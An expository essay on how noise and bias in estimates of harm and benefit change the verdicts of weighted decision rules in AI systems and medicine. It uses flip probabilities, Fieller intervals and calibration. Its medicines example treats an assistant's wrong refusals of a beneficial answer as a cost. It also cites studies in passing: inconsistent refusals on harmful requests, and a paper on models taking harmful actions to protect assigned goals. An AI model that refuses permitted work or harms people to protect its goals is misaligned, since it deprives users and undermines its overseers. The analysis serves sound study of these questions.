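# How estimation error affects the weights AI systems place on harm and benefit

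## What a harm-benefit weight is and where AI objectives use one

A harm-benefit weight is a number that sets how much a unit of harm counts against a unit of benefit when a person or a computer system decides whether to act. The simplest rule that uses one needs only two other quantities. Let B be the benefit to expect from an action and H the harm to expect from it. Multiply the harm by a fixed trade-off weight w, subtract the result from the benefit, and look at the sign:

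act if B − wH > 0; otherwise refrain.

At w = 1, harm and benefit count equally, and at w = 5, one unit of harm cancels five units of benefit. Applying the rule requires estimates of the benefit B and the harm H, and the weight multiplies any error in the estimate of H.

Rules of this shape appear in several fields. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, built a system that moderates AI output by listing the good and bad effects an answer might have and summing them with fitted weights. A beneficial effect counted 7.59% as much as a harmful one, so w was about 13. Developers who train a language model with a harm penalty reward it for helpful output and subtract a multiple of the score from a cost model, a second learned model that rates how harmful the output is. Medical researchers weight the bleeding a drug causes and subtract it from the strokes it prevents. Some moral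 theories count harm more heavily than benefit on principle. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, use the name Harm Benefit Asymmetry for the view that reasons against harming people outweigh reasons to benefit them even when the harm and the benefit are the same size. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* illustrates the view with two cases in which killing one person to save three is wrong and killing one to save billions is permissible. Read as a weight, that puts w somewhere between 3 and several billion.

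### Expected values in a common unit

An action's outcome is uncertain when the choice is made, so B and H have to be expected values, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 5 for taking it, so the walker should take it.

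The same sum fits the form B − wH. Compared with taking the umbrella, leaving it has a 40% chance of making you 5 better off, so B = 2, and a 60% chance of making you 5 worse off, so H = 3. B − H is −1, which equals the difference in expected value, 4 − 5. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) prove that the expected value of an action, minus that of a stated default action, always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Ordinary expected-value reasoning is therefore the case w = 1, and a larger w expresses an aversion to causing harm by giving it more weight than an equal benefit.

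The choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their ranking. The encyclopedia entry repeats the walk example with values of 4 for taking the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free. The order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. In the other notation, B is 1.6 and H is 1.2. Someone who weighted harm at 2 would still take the umbrella, since 1.6 − 2.4 is negative.

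Subtraction also requires that B and H be in the same unit. If a system measures benefit in hours of healthy life and harm in days, then w = 1 treats a lost day as no worse than a lost hour. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the problem to a wine importer who pays €1 million for wine and sells it for $1.5 million. At $1.25 to the euro, the wine cost $1.25 million, so the profit is $250,000. A weight can convert harm into the unit of benefit in the same way. Polymeris, Branca and colleagues (2025), in *Net Benefit of Early Anticoagulation for Stroke With Atrial Fibrillation*, used several such weights to compare early with later blood-thinning treatment after a stroke. Their unit was a repeat stroke from a blocked vessel. A clot elsewhere in the body counted as 0.9, a major bleed outside the skull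 as 0.7, and a bleed inside the skull as anywhere from 1.5 to 3.3.

Philosophers question whether every pair of goods has an exchange rate. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is doubtful that there is one correct way to compare the life of an ascetic monk with that of a happy libertine. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists incommensurable goods among four major challenges to expected-value reasoning. The linear rule does not avoid this problem, because anyone who chooses a w has already made the comparison, well or badly.

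### Verdict, margin and break-even weight

Suppose an AI assistant receives many questions about combining two common medicines. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a full answer does an average of 10 units of good per person who asks, because most of them avoid a mistake, and 2 units of harm, because a few misread it.

The rule's output, act or refrain, is its verdict. The verdict depends on the margin, which is true benefit minus w times true harm, here 10 − 2w. The assistant should answer at w = 1, where the margin is 8, and at w = 3, where it is 4. It should refrain at w = 9, where the margin is −8. A case is close when the margin is near zero, because a small change in the benefit, the harm or w would reverse the verdict.

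The break-even weight is the w at which the margin, B − wH, is zero. Solving for w gives B/H, which is 10/2 = 5 in the example. The rule is therefore equivalent to acting when the chosen weight is smaller than the ratio of benefit to harm. This form separates the chosen weight from the action's consequences, which appear only in the ratio.

### The weight as a required chance of success

Many people find it hard to say whether harm should count three times as much as benefit or nine times. A probability is easier to judge. Take an action that brings either a gain or a loss of the same size S, with probability p of the gain. Then B = pS and H = (1 − p)S, and the rule compares pS with w(1 − p)S. The size cancels, and a line of algebra leaves

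p ≥ w/(1 + w).

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives the rule in this form, except that it counts a tie as a reason to act, while the rule above counts it as a reason to refrain. The difference does not matter here. The medicines question also fits this form, since a bet with a 5 in 6 chance (about 83%) of gaining 12 and a 1 in 6 chance of losing 12 has an expected benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 2.

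| Weight w | Chance of gain required | Margin in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 | act |
| 3 | 75% | 4 | act |
| 5 | about 83% | 0 | tie |
| 9 | 90% | −8 | refrain |

When the possible harm and benefit are equally large, a weight of 9 on harm in this form requires nine successes in every ten attempts, which is stricter than it may sound.

Medicine has long used the probability form. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor treats once the probability of disease passes the threshold where treating and not treating have equal expected value. Benefit and harm usually differ in size, and *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). Here benefit is the gain from treating a patient who has the disease, and harm is the loss from treating one who does not.

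Weights can be well below 1. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and w on the unnecessary biopsy is 1/9. In their hypothetical group of 100 men, 10 have high-grade cancer. The test they assume finds 4 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Its net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3, as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone gives 10 − 90/9 = 0. At a threshold of 20%, which they treat as the upper limit of what is reasonable, w is 1/4 and biopsying everyone scores −12.5.

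The threshold w/(1 + w) rests on the questionable assumption that the loss and the gain are the same size. Sawant and Stensrud point out that a rule based only on the chances of benefit and harm counts saving a patient from death the same as sparing a patient some nausea. If the loss has size L and the gain has size G, the same algebra requires a chance of success of at least wL/(G + wL). Because w and L appear only as a product, someone who sees just the threshold cannot tell whether its designer assumed a larger loss or gave losses more weight. For example, the threshold is 67% both when the loss is twice the gain and w is 1, and when the loss equals the gain and w is 2.

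### Disagreement about values and disagreement about facts

Two reviewers want the assistant to decline the medicines question, but for different reasons. The first accepts that the answer does 10 units of good and 2 of harm, and weights harm at 9. The second weights harm at 3 but believes the answer does 4 units of harm, so the margin is 10 − 12 = −2. A study showing that the harm is 2 would change the second reviewer's mind but not the first's, because the first already accepts that figure.

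How w should be set is a question of values, while the sizes of B and H are facts that people estimate with error. Vickers and colleagues try to separate the two by relabelling the axes of their charts "preference" and "benefit". A patient with young children may care far more about catching a cancer than an older patient who dreads the procedure, and no trial will show that either is mistaken.

In practice, the numbers people use as weights often mix the two. In an example from the same guide, a drug carries a 1% risk of a serious side effect that is as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, a patient needs a 10% risk of one before treatment is worthwhile. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, 5% is enough. The required risk halves because the drug is more effective, even though nobody's values have changed.

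The weights for brain bleeds raise the same difficulty. Polymeris and colleagues chose theirs to reflect how much death and disability each event causes relative to a stroke, not how much to fear harm from treatment. The weights therefore convert bleeds into equivalent strokes, and that conversion can be wrong. According to *Reducing age bias in decision analyses of anticoagulation*, many analyses use 1.5 and test values from 1.0 to 2.0, but the right figure is unclear and probably depends on the patient's life expectancy. For somebody with a week to live, any two events that each mean a week in hospital are about equally bad, even if their effects on a younger patient would differ greatly.

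It seems better to put conversions of this sort into H, with the other estimates, and to use w only for the judgement of how much harm should count relative to benefit once both are in the same unit. In the medicines example, the 2 units of harm are already comparable with the 10 units of benefit, so a w of 3 means that the designer wants harm to count three times as much as an equal amount of benefit.

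Sometimes experts can disagree about w and still choose the same treatment. *The optimal antithrombotic strategy for post-stroke patients with atrial fibrillation* applied three published weights for brain bleeds, 1.5, 2.44 and 3.08, to the same patients. Compared with antiplatelet drugs alone, the newer anticoagulants had a positive net benefit at all three weights, between 3.65% and 3.84% a year, and the older drug warfarin had a negative one at all three. The choice of w matters more in the tuberculosis example that Sawant and Stensrud construct, where the chance that strong antibiotics leave a patient better off than no treatment is between one half and two thirds. At w = 1 the rule favours treatment, and at any w above 2 it opposes treatment wherever in that range the chance lies. Between 1 and 2, the decision depends on both the weight and the unknown chance.

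### The plug-in rule

So far the margin has used true values, which no system has. The usual practice, called the plug-in rule, is to estimate B and H and put the estimates into the formula as if they were the true values. In the medicines example, suppose both estimates are right on average, with a standard error (roughly, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 3 for benefit and 1 for harm. At w = 3 the true margin is 4, so the assistant should answer. But if the estimates come out at 8 for benefit and 3 for harm, the plug-in rule computes 8 − 9 = −1 and the assistant refrains, even though neither error is unusual for estimates this noisy.

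There is a reasonable case for plugging in the estimate despite its error. Vickers and colleagues describe a traveller in a hurry whose records show that one bus route takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35. The difference is not statistically significant, but the traveller should still take the first bus, because they have to choose one and its estimated time is shorter. This is hard to dispute when the traveller has no other information and the records are as likely to understate one route's time as the other's.

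A harm-benefit rule differs from the bus timetable only in that it multiplies one of its estimates by w before comparing them. The stroke trial shows the effect in real data. Only 4 of the 1,966 patients whom Polymeris and colleagues analysed had a brain bleed within 30 days, 2 in each treatment group. Raising the weight on those bleeds from 1.5 to 3.3 therefore barely changed the estimated net benefit of early treatment, from 1.73 to 1.72 weighted events prevented per 100 patients. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.06 to 3.40 at the lower weight and from −0.63 to 3.98 at the higher one. The plug-in verdict was the same at both weights, but at the higher one the data no longer ruled out net harm from early treatment.

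## How random error in the estimates changes the verdict

In the medicines example, the true benefit is 10 and the true harm is 2, so the assistant should have answered at a weight of 3, but noisy estimates made it refuse. We can use elementary probability to calculate how often this will happen if we assume that the estimates are right on average and that their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The first assumption is needed because errors that lean in one direction do a different kind of damage.

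### The flip probability

The estimated margin equals the true margin, B − wH, plus the error in benefit, minus w times the error in harm. Let s be the standard deviation of that combined error, which is roughly its typical size. The usual formula for the variance of a difference gives

s² = σB² + w²σH² − 2wρσBσH.

Here σB and σH are the standard errors of the benefit and harm estimates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates. It is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always rises as the other falls.

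The verdict flips when the combined error pushes the estimated margin across zero. For normal errors, the chance of this is

flip probability = Φ(−|B − wH| / s).

The vertical bars give the size of the margin without its sign. Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is about 16% and Φ(−2) is about 2.3%. The result depends only on the ratio of the margin to s.

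Raising the weight w affects this ratio both by changing the margin and by magnifying the effect of errors in the harm estimate. An error of 1 unit in that estimate shifts the estimated margin by 3 units at w = 3 and by 20 units at w = 20. In the medicines example, the standard errors are 3 for benefit and 1 for harm. If the errors are uncorrelated, benefit and harm each contribute 9 to s² at w = 3. At w = 20, harm contributes 400 of the total 409.

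| Weight w | True margin | s | Flip probability | Expected loss (benefit units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 17% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.8 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | 10.4 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 20 | −30 | 20.2 | 7% | 2.1 |

Increasing the weight w makes refusals more reliable only up to a point. As w grows, the margin approaches −2w and s approaches w, so their ratio approaches 2 in size, which is the true harm divided by its standard error. The flip probability therefore never falls below 2.3% when the correct verdict is to refuse, however large the weight. The remaining flips occur when the harm estimate is zero or negative, because a larger weight on such an estimate does not produce an objection.

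Averaging four independent estimates of each quantity halves both standard errors. This cuts the flip probability at w = 3 from 17% to 3% and the floor from 2.3% to about 0.003%. At w = 5, the flip probability stays at 50% whatever the standard errors are, because the true margin is exactly zero.

### What a flip costs

A flipped verdict at w = 5 makes no difference to the outcome's value, since answering and declining are equally good there. The expected loss from noise is the flip probability multiplied by the size of the margin, shown in the last column of the table. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2021) derives the same product for a doctor choosing between two treatments and calls it expected regret.

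Random error is most likely to flip the verdict near the boundary, where a flip causes the smallest loss. Flips far from the boundary cause larger losses but are rare, so for a given s the expected loss is largest at a margin of about 0.75s, where the flip probability is 23% and the expected loss is 0.17s.

In one of Manski's cases, a doctor can either watch a patient or treat at once. Watching is worth 1 if the patient stays well and 0 if the patient falls ill, while treatment is worth 1/2 either way, so treatment is right when the chance of illness is above 1/2. With no data, the doctor could lose as much as 1/2. If the doctor has seen one earlier patient of the same kind and treats only if that patient fell ill, the expected loss is at most 1/16. It reaches 1/16 when the chance of illness is 1/4, because the doctor then has a 1/4 chance of choosing wrongly and the wrong choice loses 1/4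 on average.

Researchers who plan clinical trials usually set an acceptable probability of error without multiplying it by the loss the error would cause. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that a given probability of error should be less acceptable when the potential loss is larger. He discusses a melanoma trial that compared removing lymph nodes with observing them. Its investigators accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which implies a tolerable expected loss of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and his colleague Tetenov counted lymphedema, a swelling that the surgery can cause, as a loss of one fifth of the value of survival. On that basis, 488 patients would have been enough to keep the expected loss within 0.0085, whereas the trial enrolled 1,939. The smaller figure depends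 on accepting 0.0085 as the target, although the investigators never expressed their tolerance for error as an expected loss.

In the medicines example, the expected loss keeps growing at large weights, reaching 5.5 at w = 100, because the flip probability has almost stopped falling while the margin keeps widening. This loss is in units of benefit, with each unit of harm counted as w units of benefit. Measured in units of harm, it falls from 0.17 at w = 10 to 0.10 at w = 20 and 0.05 at w = 100. The larger figures are the right ones for a designer who thinks harm matters 100 times as much as benefit. But if a designer thinks the two matter equally and set w = 20 only as a precaution, the answer does 8 units of net good by that designer's own values, so the 7% of cases in which noise leads the system to give it are the ones that turn out well.

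The flip formula also requires the true margin, which nobody applying the rule knows. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, take the decision-maker's perspective, using a model of halving air pollution from traffic. They estimate that this would prevent 375 strokes a year, with a 95% range of 118 to 806, and suppose the policy is worth adopting only if it prevents more than 500. Because the estimate is below 500, the decision-maker doesn't adopt the policy. If the true figure is 200, that is still the right decision, so nothing is lost even though the estimate was badly wrong. If the true figure is 600, the decision-maker loses a benefit equivalent to preventing 100 strokes a year.

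The expected loss from deciding now is the average of such losses over all the possible true values. When the uncertainty is normally distributed, the unit normal loss integral gives this average. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace the integral to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. When the estimated margin is zero, the expected loss is about 0.4s. Suppose the assistant's estimates were exactly 10 and 2 and it had no other information. At w = 5 its expected loss would be 2.3 units, even though the table shows no loss for a true tie at that weight, because an estimated tie is usually not a true one. Further information is most valuable when the estimates tie.

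### Errors that move together

The table assumes the errors are unrelated, but benefit and harm estimates often share a source. If the assistant overestimates how many people will act on its answer, it overestimates both the benefit and the harm, and the two errors partly cancel in the subtraction. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the flip probability at w = 3 drops from 17% to 9%. If the assistant underestimates how many readers will misunderstand the answer, it puts the benefit too high and the harm too low. With ρ = −0.5, the flip probability rises to 22%. Correlation matters less at large weights, where the harm term dominates s. At w = 20, a ρ of 0.5 lowers the flip probability only from 7% to 5%.

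Health economists use the same variance formula to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. They multiply the extra survival by the value of a year of life and subtract the extra cost, so their weight is on the benefit. In *Power and sample size calculation for incremental net benefit*, Everest, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a positive correlation between cost and survival in all four Canadian cancer trials they examined. With a year of life valued at $100,000, allowing for the correlation reduced the variance by 2% to 7% in three of the trials. In the fourth, a trial for advanced colorectal cancer with a correlation of 0.44, it reduced the variance by 36%, which lowers s by 20%. Assuming independence was cautious in these trials, but it would have understated the flip probability if the correlations had been negative.

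The bet between a gain and an equally large loss is the extreme case. Any error in p, the chance of the gain, raises one estimate by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so ρ is −1. The size of the stakes and the factor 1 + w appear in both the margin and s, so they cancel, leaving

flip probability = Φ(−|p − w/(1 + w)| / σp),

where σp is the standard error of the estimated chance of success. In this form the weight sets the required chance of success and does nothing else to the noise. If the assistant treats the medicines question as a bet with a 5 in 6 chance of success, and knows that chance with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the flip probability is about 5% at w = 3 and 9% at w = 9.

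### Errors by a factor

People who estimate rare harms often say that a figure could be three times too high or too low. Such errors multiply the true value, and they are common when an estimate is a product of uncertain numbers, such as how many people will read an answer, how many of them will misread it and how badly each will suffer.

To handle them, rewrite the rule as "act if B/H is greater than w" and take logarithms. If the errors in log benefit and log harm are normal and centred on zero, then

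flip probability = Φ(−|ln(w / w\*)| / τ),

where w\* is the break-even weight B/H, ln is the natural logarithm and τ is the standard deviation of the combined error. With uncorrelated errors, τ² is the sum of the squares of the two log standard errors. The weight no longer magnifies the noise. All that counts is how many times larger or smaller w is than the break-even weight.

A log standard error of 1 means that about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. If both estimates are that rough, τ is 1.41. A weight of twice the break-even value then has a flip probability of 31%, since ln 2 / 1.41 = 0.49, and so does a weight of half that value. In the medicines example, w = 2.5 and w = 10 would each give the wrong verdict nearly a third of the time. The flip probability falls to 5% when the weight is about ten times the break-even value, or a tenth of it.

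When an estimate is wrong by a factor, it is still positive, so a large enough weight always outweighs the benefit and the flip probability falls towards zero. The expected loss peaks at about 5 units near w = 30, then declines to 3.2 at w = 100, where it was still rising with additive errors. A designer considering an extreme weight therefore needs to know whether the harm estimate can be zero, as it can when an evaluation counts incidents in a limited sample.

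Factors shared by benefit and harm also cancel out of their ratio. If the assistant doubles its estimate of how many people will follow its advice, its estimates of benefit and harm both double.

### A confidence interval for the break-even weight

The rule compares w with B/H, and Fieller's theorem shows how precisely the data determine that ratio when the estimates are normally distributed. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) gives the procedure, which uses the same quantities as the flip probability. A candidate weight belongs in the 95% confidence set if the estimated margin at that weight, divided by s, lies between −1.96 and 1.96, because the data are then compatible with a true margin of zero.

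Suppose the estimates in the medicines example are exactly 10 and 2, with uncorrelated errors. The estimated break-even weight is then 5, and solving Fieller's equation gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 250.

The upper end is so high because the harm estimate is only 2 standard errors above zero, just above the 1.96 cut-off. The true harm could therefore be close to zero, which would make the true ratio very large. If the estimate were 1.5 standard errors above zero instead of 2, the set would have no upper limit and would contain every positive weight above about 2. It would also contain weights below about −21, which correspond to an answer that prevents more harm than it causes and so would be right at any positive weight.

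A drawing in von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, makes this easier to see. Put harm on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical one, so that a line from the origin to the pair of estimates has a slope equal to the break-even weight. Draw an ellipse around the estimates to represent their uncertainty, then draw the two lines from the origin that just touch it. The slopes between those lines form the confidence set. There are three cases:

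- If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, where harm is zero, the set is an ordinary interval.
- If the ellipse crosses that axis but does not contain the origin, the slopes pass through the vertical and have no upper limit.
- If the ellipse contains the origin, every slope is possible. Estimates of 4 for benefit and 1 for harm, with the same standard errors, would rule out no weight at all.

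Von Luxburg and Franz prove that, over repeated samples of normal data, these sets contain the true ratio exactly as often as they should.

A method must sometimes give an unlimited interval if its stated confidence is to be reliable. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method which never gives an unbounded set can fall short of its stated confidence by an arbitrarily large amount. One common method that always gives finite limits approximates the ratio by a straight line. In the medicines example it gives −0.7 to 10.7, which is much narrower than the Fieller interval of 1.6 to 250. The approximation works well when the denominator is many standard errors from zero, but two is too few. If analysts report a ratio only when its Fieller interval is finite, the reported intervals can have coverage much lower than 95%.

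This happened in the stroke trial by Polymeris and colleagues. Brain bleeds were equally rare in both treatment groups, so the estimated extra harm from early treatment was close to zero. The interval for net benefit included zero at a weight of 3.3 but not at 1.5, so the confidence set for the break-even weight starts between 1.5 and 3.3. Because there were so few bleeds, the set has no upper limit.

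Charting the estimated weighted net benefit and its confidence interval at each weight of interest is often simpler than reporting the ratio. Everest and colleagues note that the confidence limits for the weighted net benefit cross zero exactly at the Fieller limits, so the chart contains the same information, and all its values are finite.

### From one case to many

Across many requests, the share of verdicts that noise changes is the average of the requests' flip probabilities. Requests far from the boundary add almost nothing to that average. When s is small compared with the spread of margins, integrating the flip formula gives a share of about 0.8 × s × the density of requests at a margin of zero, where density means the fraction of requests per unit of margin.

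For example, if 1,000 questions have margins spread evenly from −40 to 40, and s = 4.2 as at w = 3, noise changes about 42 verdicts. If the margins run only from −10 to 10, it changes about 170, although the estimates are no worse. The same integration shows that the average loss per case is proportional to s squared. Halving the noise therefore halves the number of flips and cuts the loss to a quarter, because the remaining flips are closer to the boundary. The vulnerable requests are those with break-even weights near w, so raising w from 3 to 20 makes a different set of requests vulnerable.

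Medical prediction models show the same concentration. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* examines a model that estimates the risk of acute kidney injury, where patients above a 10% risk get closer monitoring. With data on 20,413 people, the average chance of putting someone on the wrong side of the threshold was 2.2%. The median chance was zero and the maximum was 50%, the value the flip formula gives for a case exactly on the threshold. With data on 511 people, the minimum that standard sample-size criteria required, the classifications were less stable.

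Outside such calculations the true risk is unknown, so researchers often measure how consistent a model's predictions are. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes refitting the model on resampled data and counting how often each person's predicted class changes.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a comparable test on language models, giving 876 harmful requests to four small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with varying random seeds and temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

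The changes were spread very unevenly. Of 112 copyright requests, where it is debatable whether complying does harm, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. This fits the idea that flips cluster near a boundary, though Larsen did not measure each request's margin. His percentages are not flip probabilities, because they count any disagreement in 20 runs and compare the runs with each other rather than with a correct verdict. Some of the disagreement came from the labelling model. Even with the temperature at zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs.

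## When harm or benefit is misjudged in one direction

More data reduces random error because overestimates and underestimates cancel, but it does not reduce an error that every estimate shares. Suppose the assistant's estimates of harm in the medicines example centre on 4 units when the true figure is 2, with the same noise as before. At w = 3 its estimated margin centres on 10 − 12 = −2, so it wrongly refuses 68% of the time. Averaging four estimates of each quantity raises that rate to 83%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 97%.

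### The effective weight

If every harm estimate is k times the true harm, the rule computes

B − w(kH) = B − (wk)H.

A system that gives harm a weight of w but estimates it at k times its true size makes the same decisions as a system with perfect estimates and a weight of wk. The product wk is therefore the effective weight on true harm. If a designer sets w = 5 and the system estimates harms at 40% of their size, the effective weight is 2. The system then acts in every case with a break-even weight between 2 and 5, where the designer wanted it to refrain. For a bet with equal stakes, the required chance of success drops from 83% to 67%.

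Errors in benefit work the other way. If estimated benefit is m times true benefit, the effective weight is wk/m, so halving every benefit has the same effect as doubling every harm. The medicines question has a break-even weight of 5, which gives these verdicts:

| Nominal weight | Harm estimated at | Benefit estimated at | Effective weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 3 | act |
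| 3 | 200% | 100% | 6 | refrain |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 6 | refrain |
| 9 | 40% | 100% | 3.6 | act |
| 9 | 40% | 40% | 9 | refrain |

The factor k may also differ between kinds of harm. A system that overstates rare harms and understates common ones gives rare harms a higher effective weight, even though its designer chose a single weight for both.

### Inferring a weight from decisions

An observer who knows the true benefits and harms of requests, and sees which ones the assistant answers, can find the effective weight on harm, which is the ratio of benefit to harm at which the assistant switches between answering and refusing. If that ratio is 6, the designer may have weighted harm at 6 with accurate estimates, or at 3 with harms estimated at double their true size. Observing more decisions will not show which is the case.

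Economists face this problem when they study doctors and judges. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, notes that researchers don't know these people's preferences or what information they had. The paper works out which extra assumptions would let a researcher detect mistaken predictions anyway. Other economists use extra data. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), every attempt to identify beliefs without assuming that people value outcomes the same way in every state of the world uses data beyond ordinary choices, such as hypothetical choices with the probabilities given.

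*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a test in which a model first estimates the probability of an event from given evidence. In a fresh context, the model gets the same evidence with a decision to make, and reports both a probability and an action. Acting incurs a loss of cFP if the event is false, and holding back incurs a loss of cFN if it is true, so acting is right when the probability exceeds the usual threshold of w/(1 + w), where w = cFP/cFN. If the two probabilities differ, the model's belief has shifted. If the action does not follow from the second probability, the model has misapplied the losses. Before the paper's additional training, models failed even in this simple setting.

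Two other studies compared models' stated estimates with their choices and found opposite results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors hardly mattered, even under severe penalties. Their estimates were sound, but they effectively gave harm too little weight. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models avoided all kinds of risks, including extreme sports, yet often rated the same risks as less worrying than people did. This suggests that they gave harm a high weight rather than overestimating it. Both interpretations assume that models base their choices on the estimates they state, which is hard to verify.

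A model's rankings of harms have the same limitation. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) has models compare goals with goals and harms with harms, then fits a separate scale to each set of answers. The fitted order matched 98% of the harm comparisons, so the models judged severity very consistently. However, each scale is centred on its own average, so the comparisons alone do not determine how important a goal must be to offset a given amount of harm, or whether the model judges harms at their true size.

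### Errors of a fixed size

Some biases add a constant instead of multiplying. If every harm estimate is too high by c, the rule becomes

act if B − wH > wc,

so an action has to clear a bar of wc instead of zero. With w = 3 and one extra unit of harm, the bar is 3. The medicines question has a margin of 4 and still clears it. A question with a tenth of the stakes (benefit 1, harm 0.2) has a margin of 0.4 and fails, while one with ten times the stakes clears it easily. All three have a break-even weight of 5, so an error of scale would treat them alike. If an assistant's wrong refusals cluster among trivial requests, an additive error is the more likely cause.

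Rating scales can produce this error. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, even a harmless answer scores at least 1, so a designer who puts the scores straight into the rule adds a constant penalty to every answer. The scale also compresses large differences. If the worst harms are a thousand times as bad as the mildest, scoring them 5 and 1 gives the worst harms only 1/200 of the weight they should have relative to the mildest.

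### Calibration at a fixed threshold

Many systems estimate a probability and act when it passes a threshold. Such estimates are calibrated if events given a probability of x% happen about x% of the time. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, describe departures from calibration with two numbers, a and b. In terms of odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not), their model is

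true odds = eᵃ × (estimated odds)ᵇ.

When b = 1, the estimates are too high if a is negative and too low if a is positive. When b is below 1, the estimates are too extreme, so they understate small risks and overstate large ones. When b is above 1, they are not extreme enough.

A rule with weight w acts when the estimated odds of success exceed w. Substituting w into the formula gives an effective weight of eᵃwᵇ. With a 20% treatment threshold, w is 1/4. If b = 1 and a = −1, doctors who follow the estimates treat patients whose true risk is as low as 8%, and if a = 1 they wait until it reaches 40%. Overconfidence pulls the effective weight towards 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a nominal weight of 9 acts as 3, and a nominal weight of 1/9 acts as 1/3.

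The area under the curve (AUC), a common test of prediction models, does not detect these errors. It is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the condition above a random person who does not. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 10 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would then hear that his risk was 4% and probably skip the biopsy.

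Ordinary machine-learning practice can create an error of this size. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. The researchers oversampled the rare cases for training, which made aneurysms look far more common than they are. Before correction, there were only 5.4% as many aneurysms as the model predicted, so it overstated risk about 18-fold on average. Adjusting only the intercept (*a* above) made the predicted total agree with the observed total.

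For a single decision, calibration matters most at the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that when true risk rises with the score, recalibration can improve the decisions if and only if the score is miscalibrated at the threshold. Because the weight sets the threshold, a miscalibrated score can work well at one weight and badly at another.

### When a model does worse than no model

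Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to see this across many weights at once. The method repeats the net-benefit calculation from the biopsy example at every treatment threshold t. With the odds t/(1 − t) as the weight on an unnecessary treatment, the net benefit of a model is

(true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients.

Plotting net benefit against the threshold probability t gives a decision curve. The chart also shows two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit when t is below the event rate (the share of patients who have the condition) and a negative one when t is above it.

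Van Calster and Vickers used such curves to measure the damage from miscalibration. They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate (1%, 20% or 70%) and quality of predictor, calculated every patient's true risk, and then distorted the risks by changing a or b, which left the ranking of patients intact. Miscalibration reduced net benefit throughout and sometimes made the model worse than no model.

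| Error in the estimated risks | Worse than treating no one | Worse than treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | at some thresholds above the event rate | no |
| Too low | no | at some thresholds below the event rate |
| Too extreme | at some thresholds above the event rate | at some thresholds below the event rate |
| Too timid | no | no |

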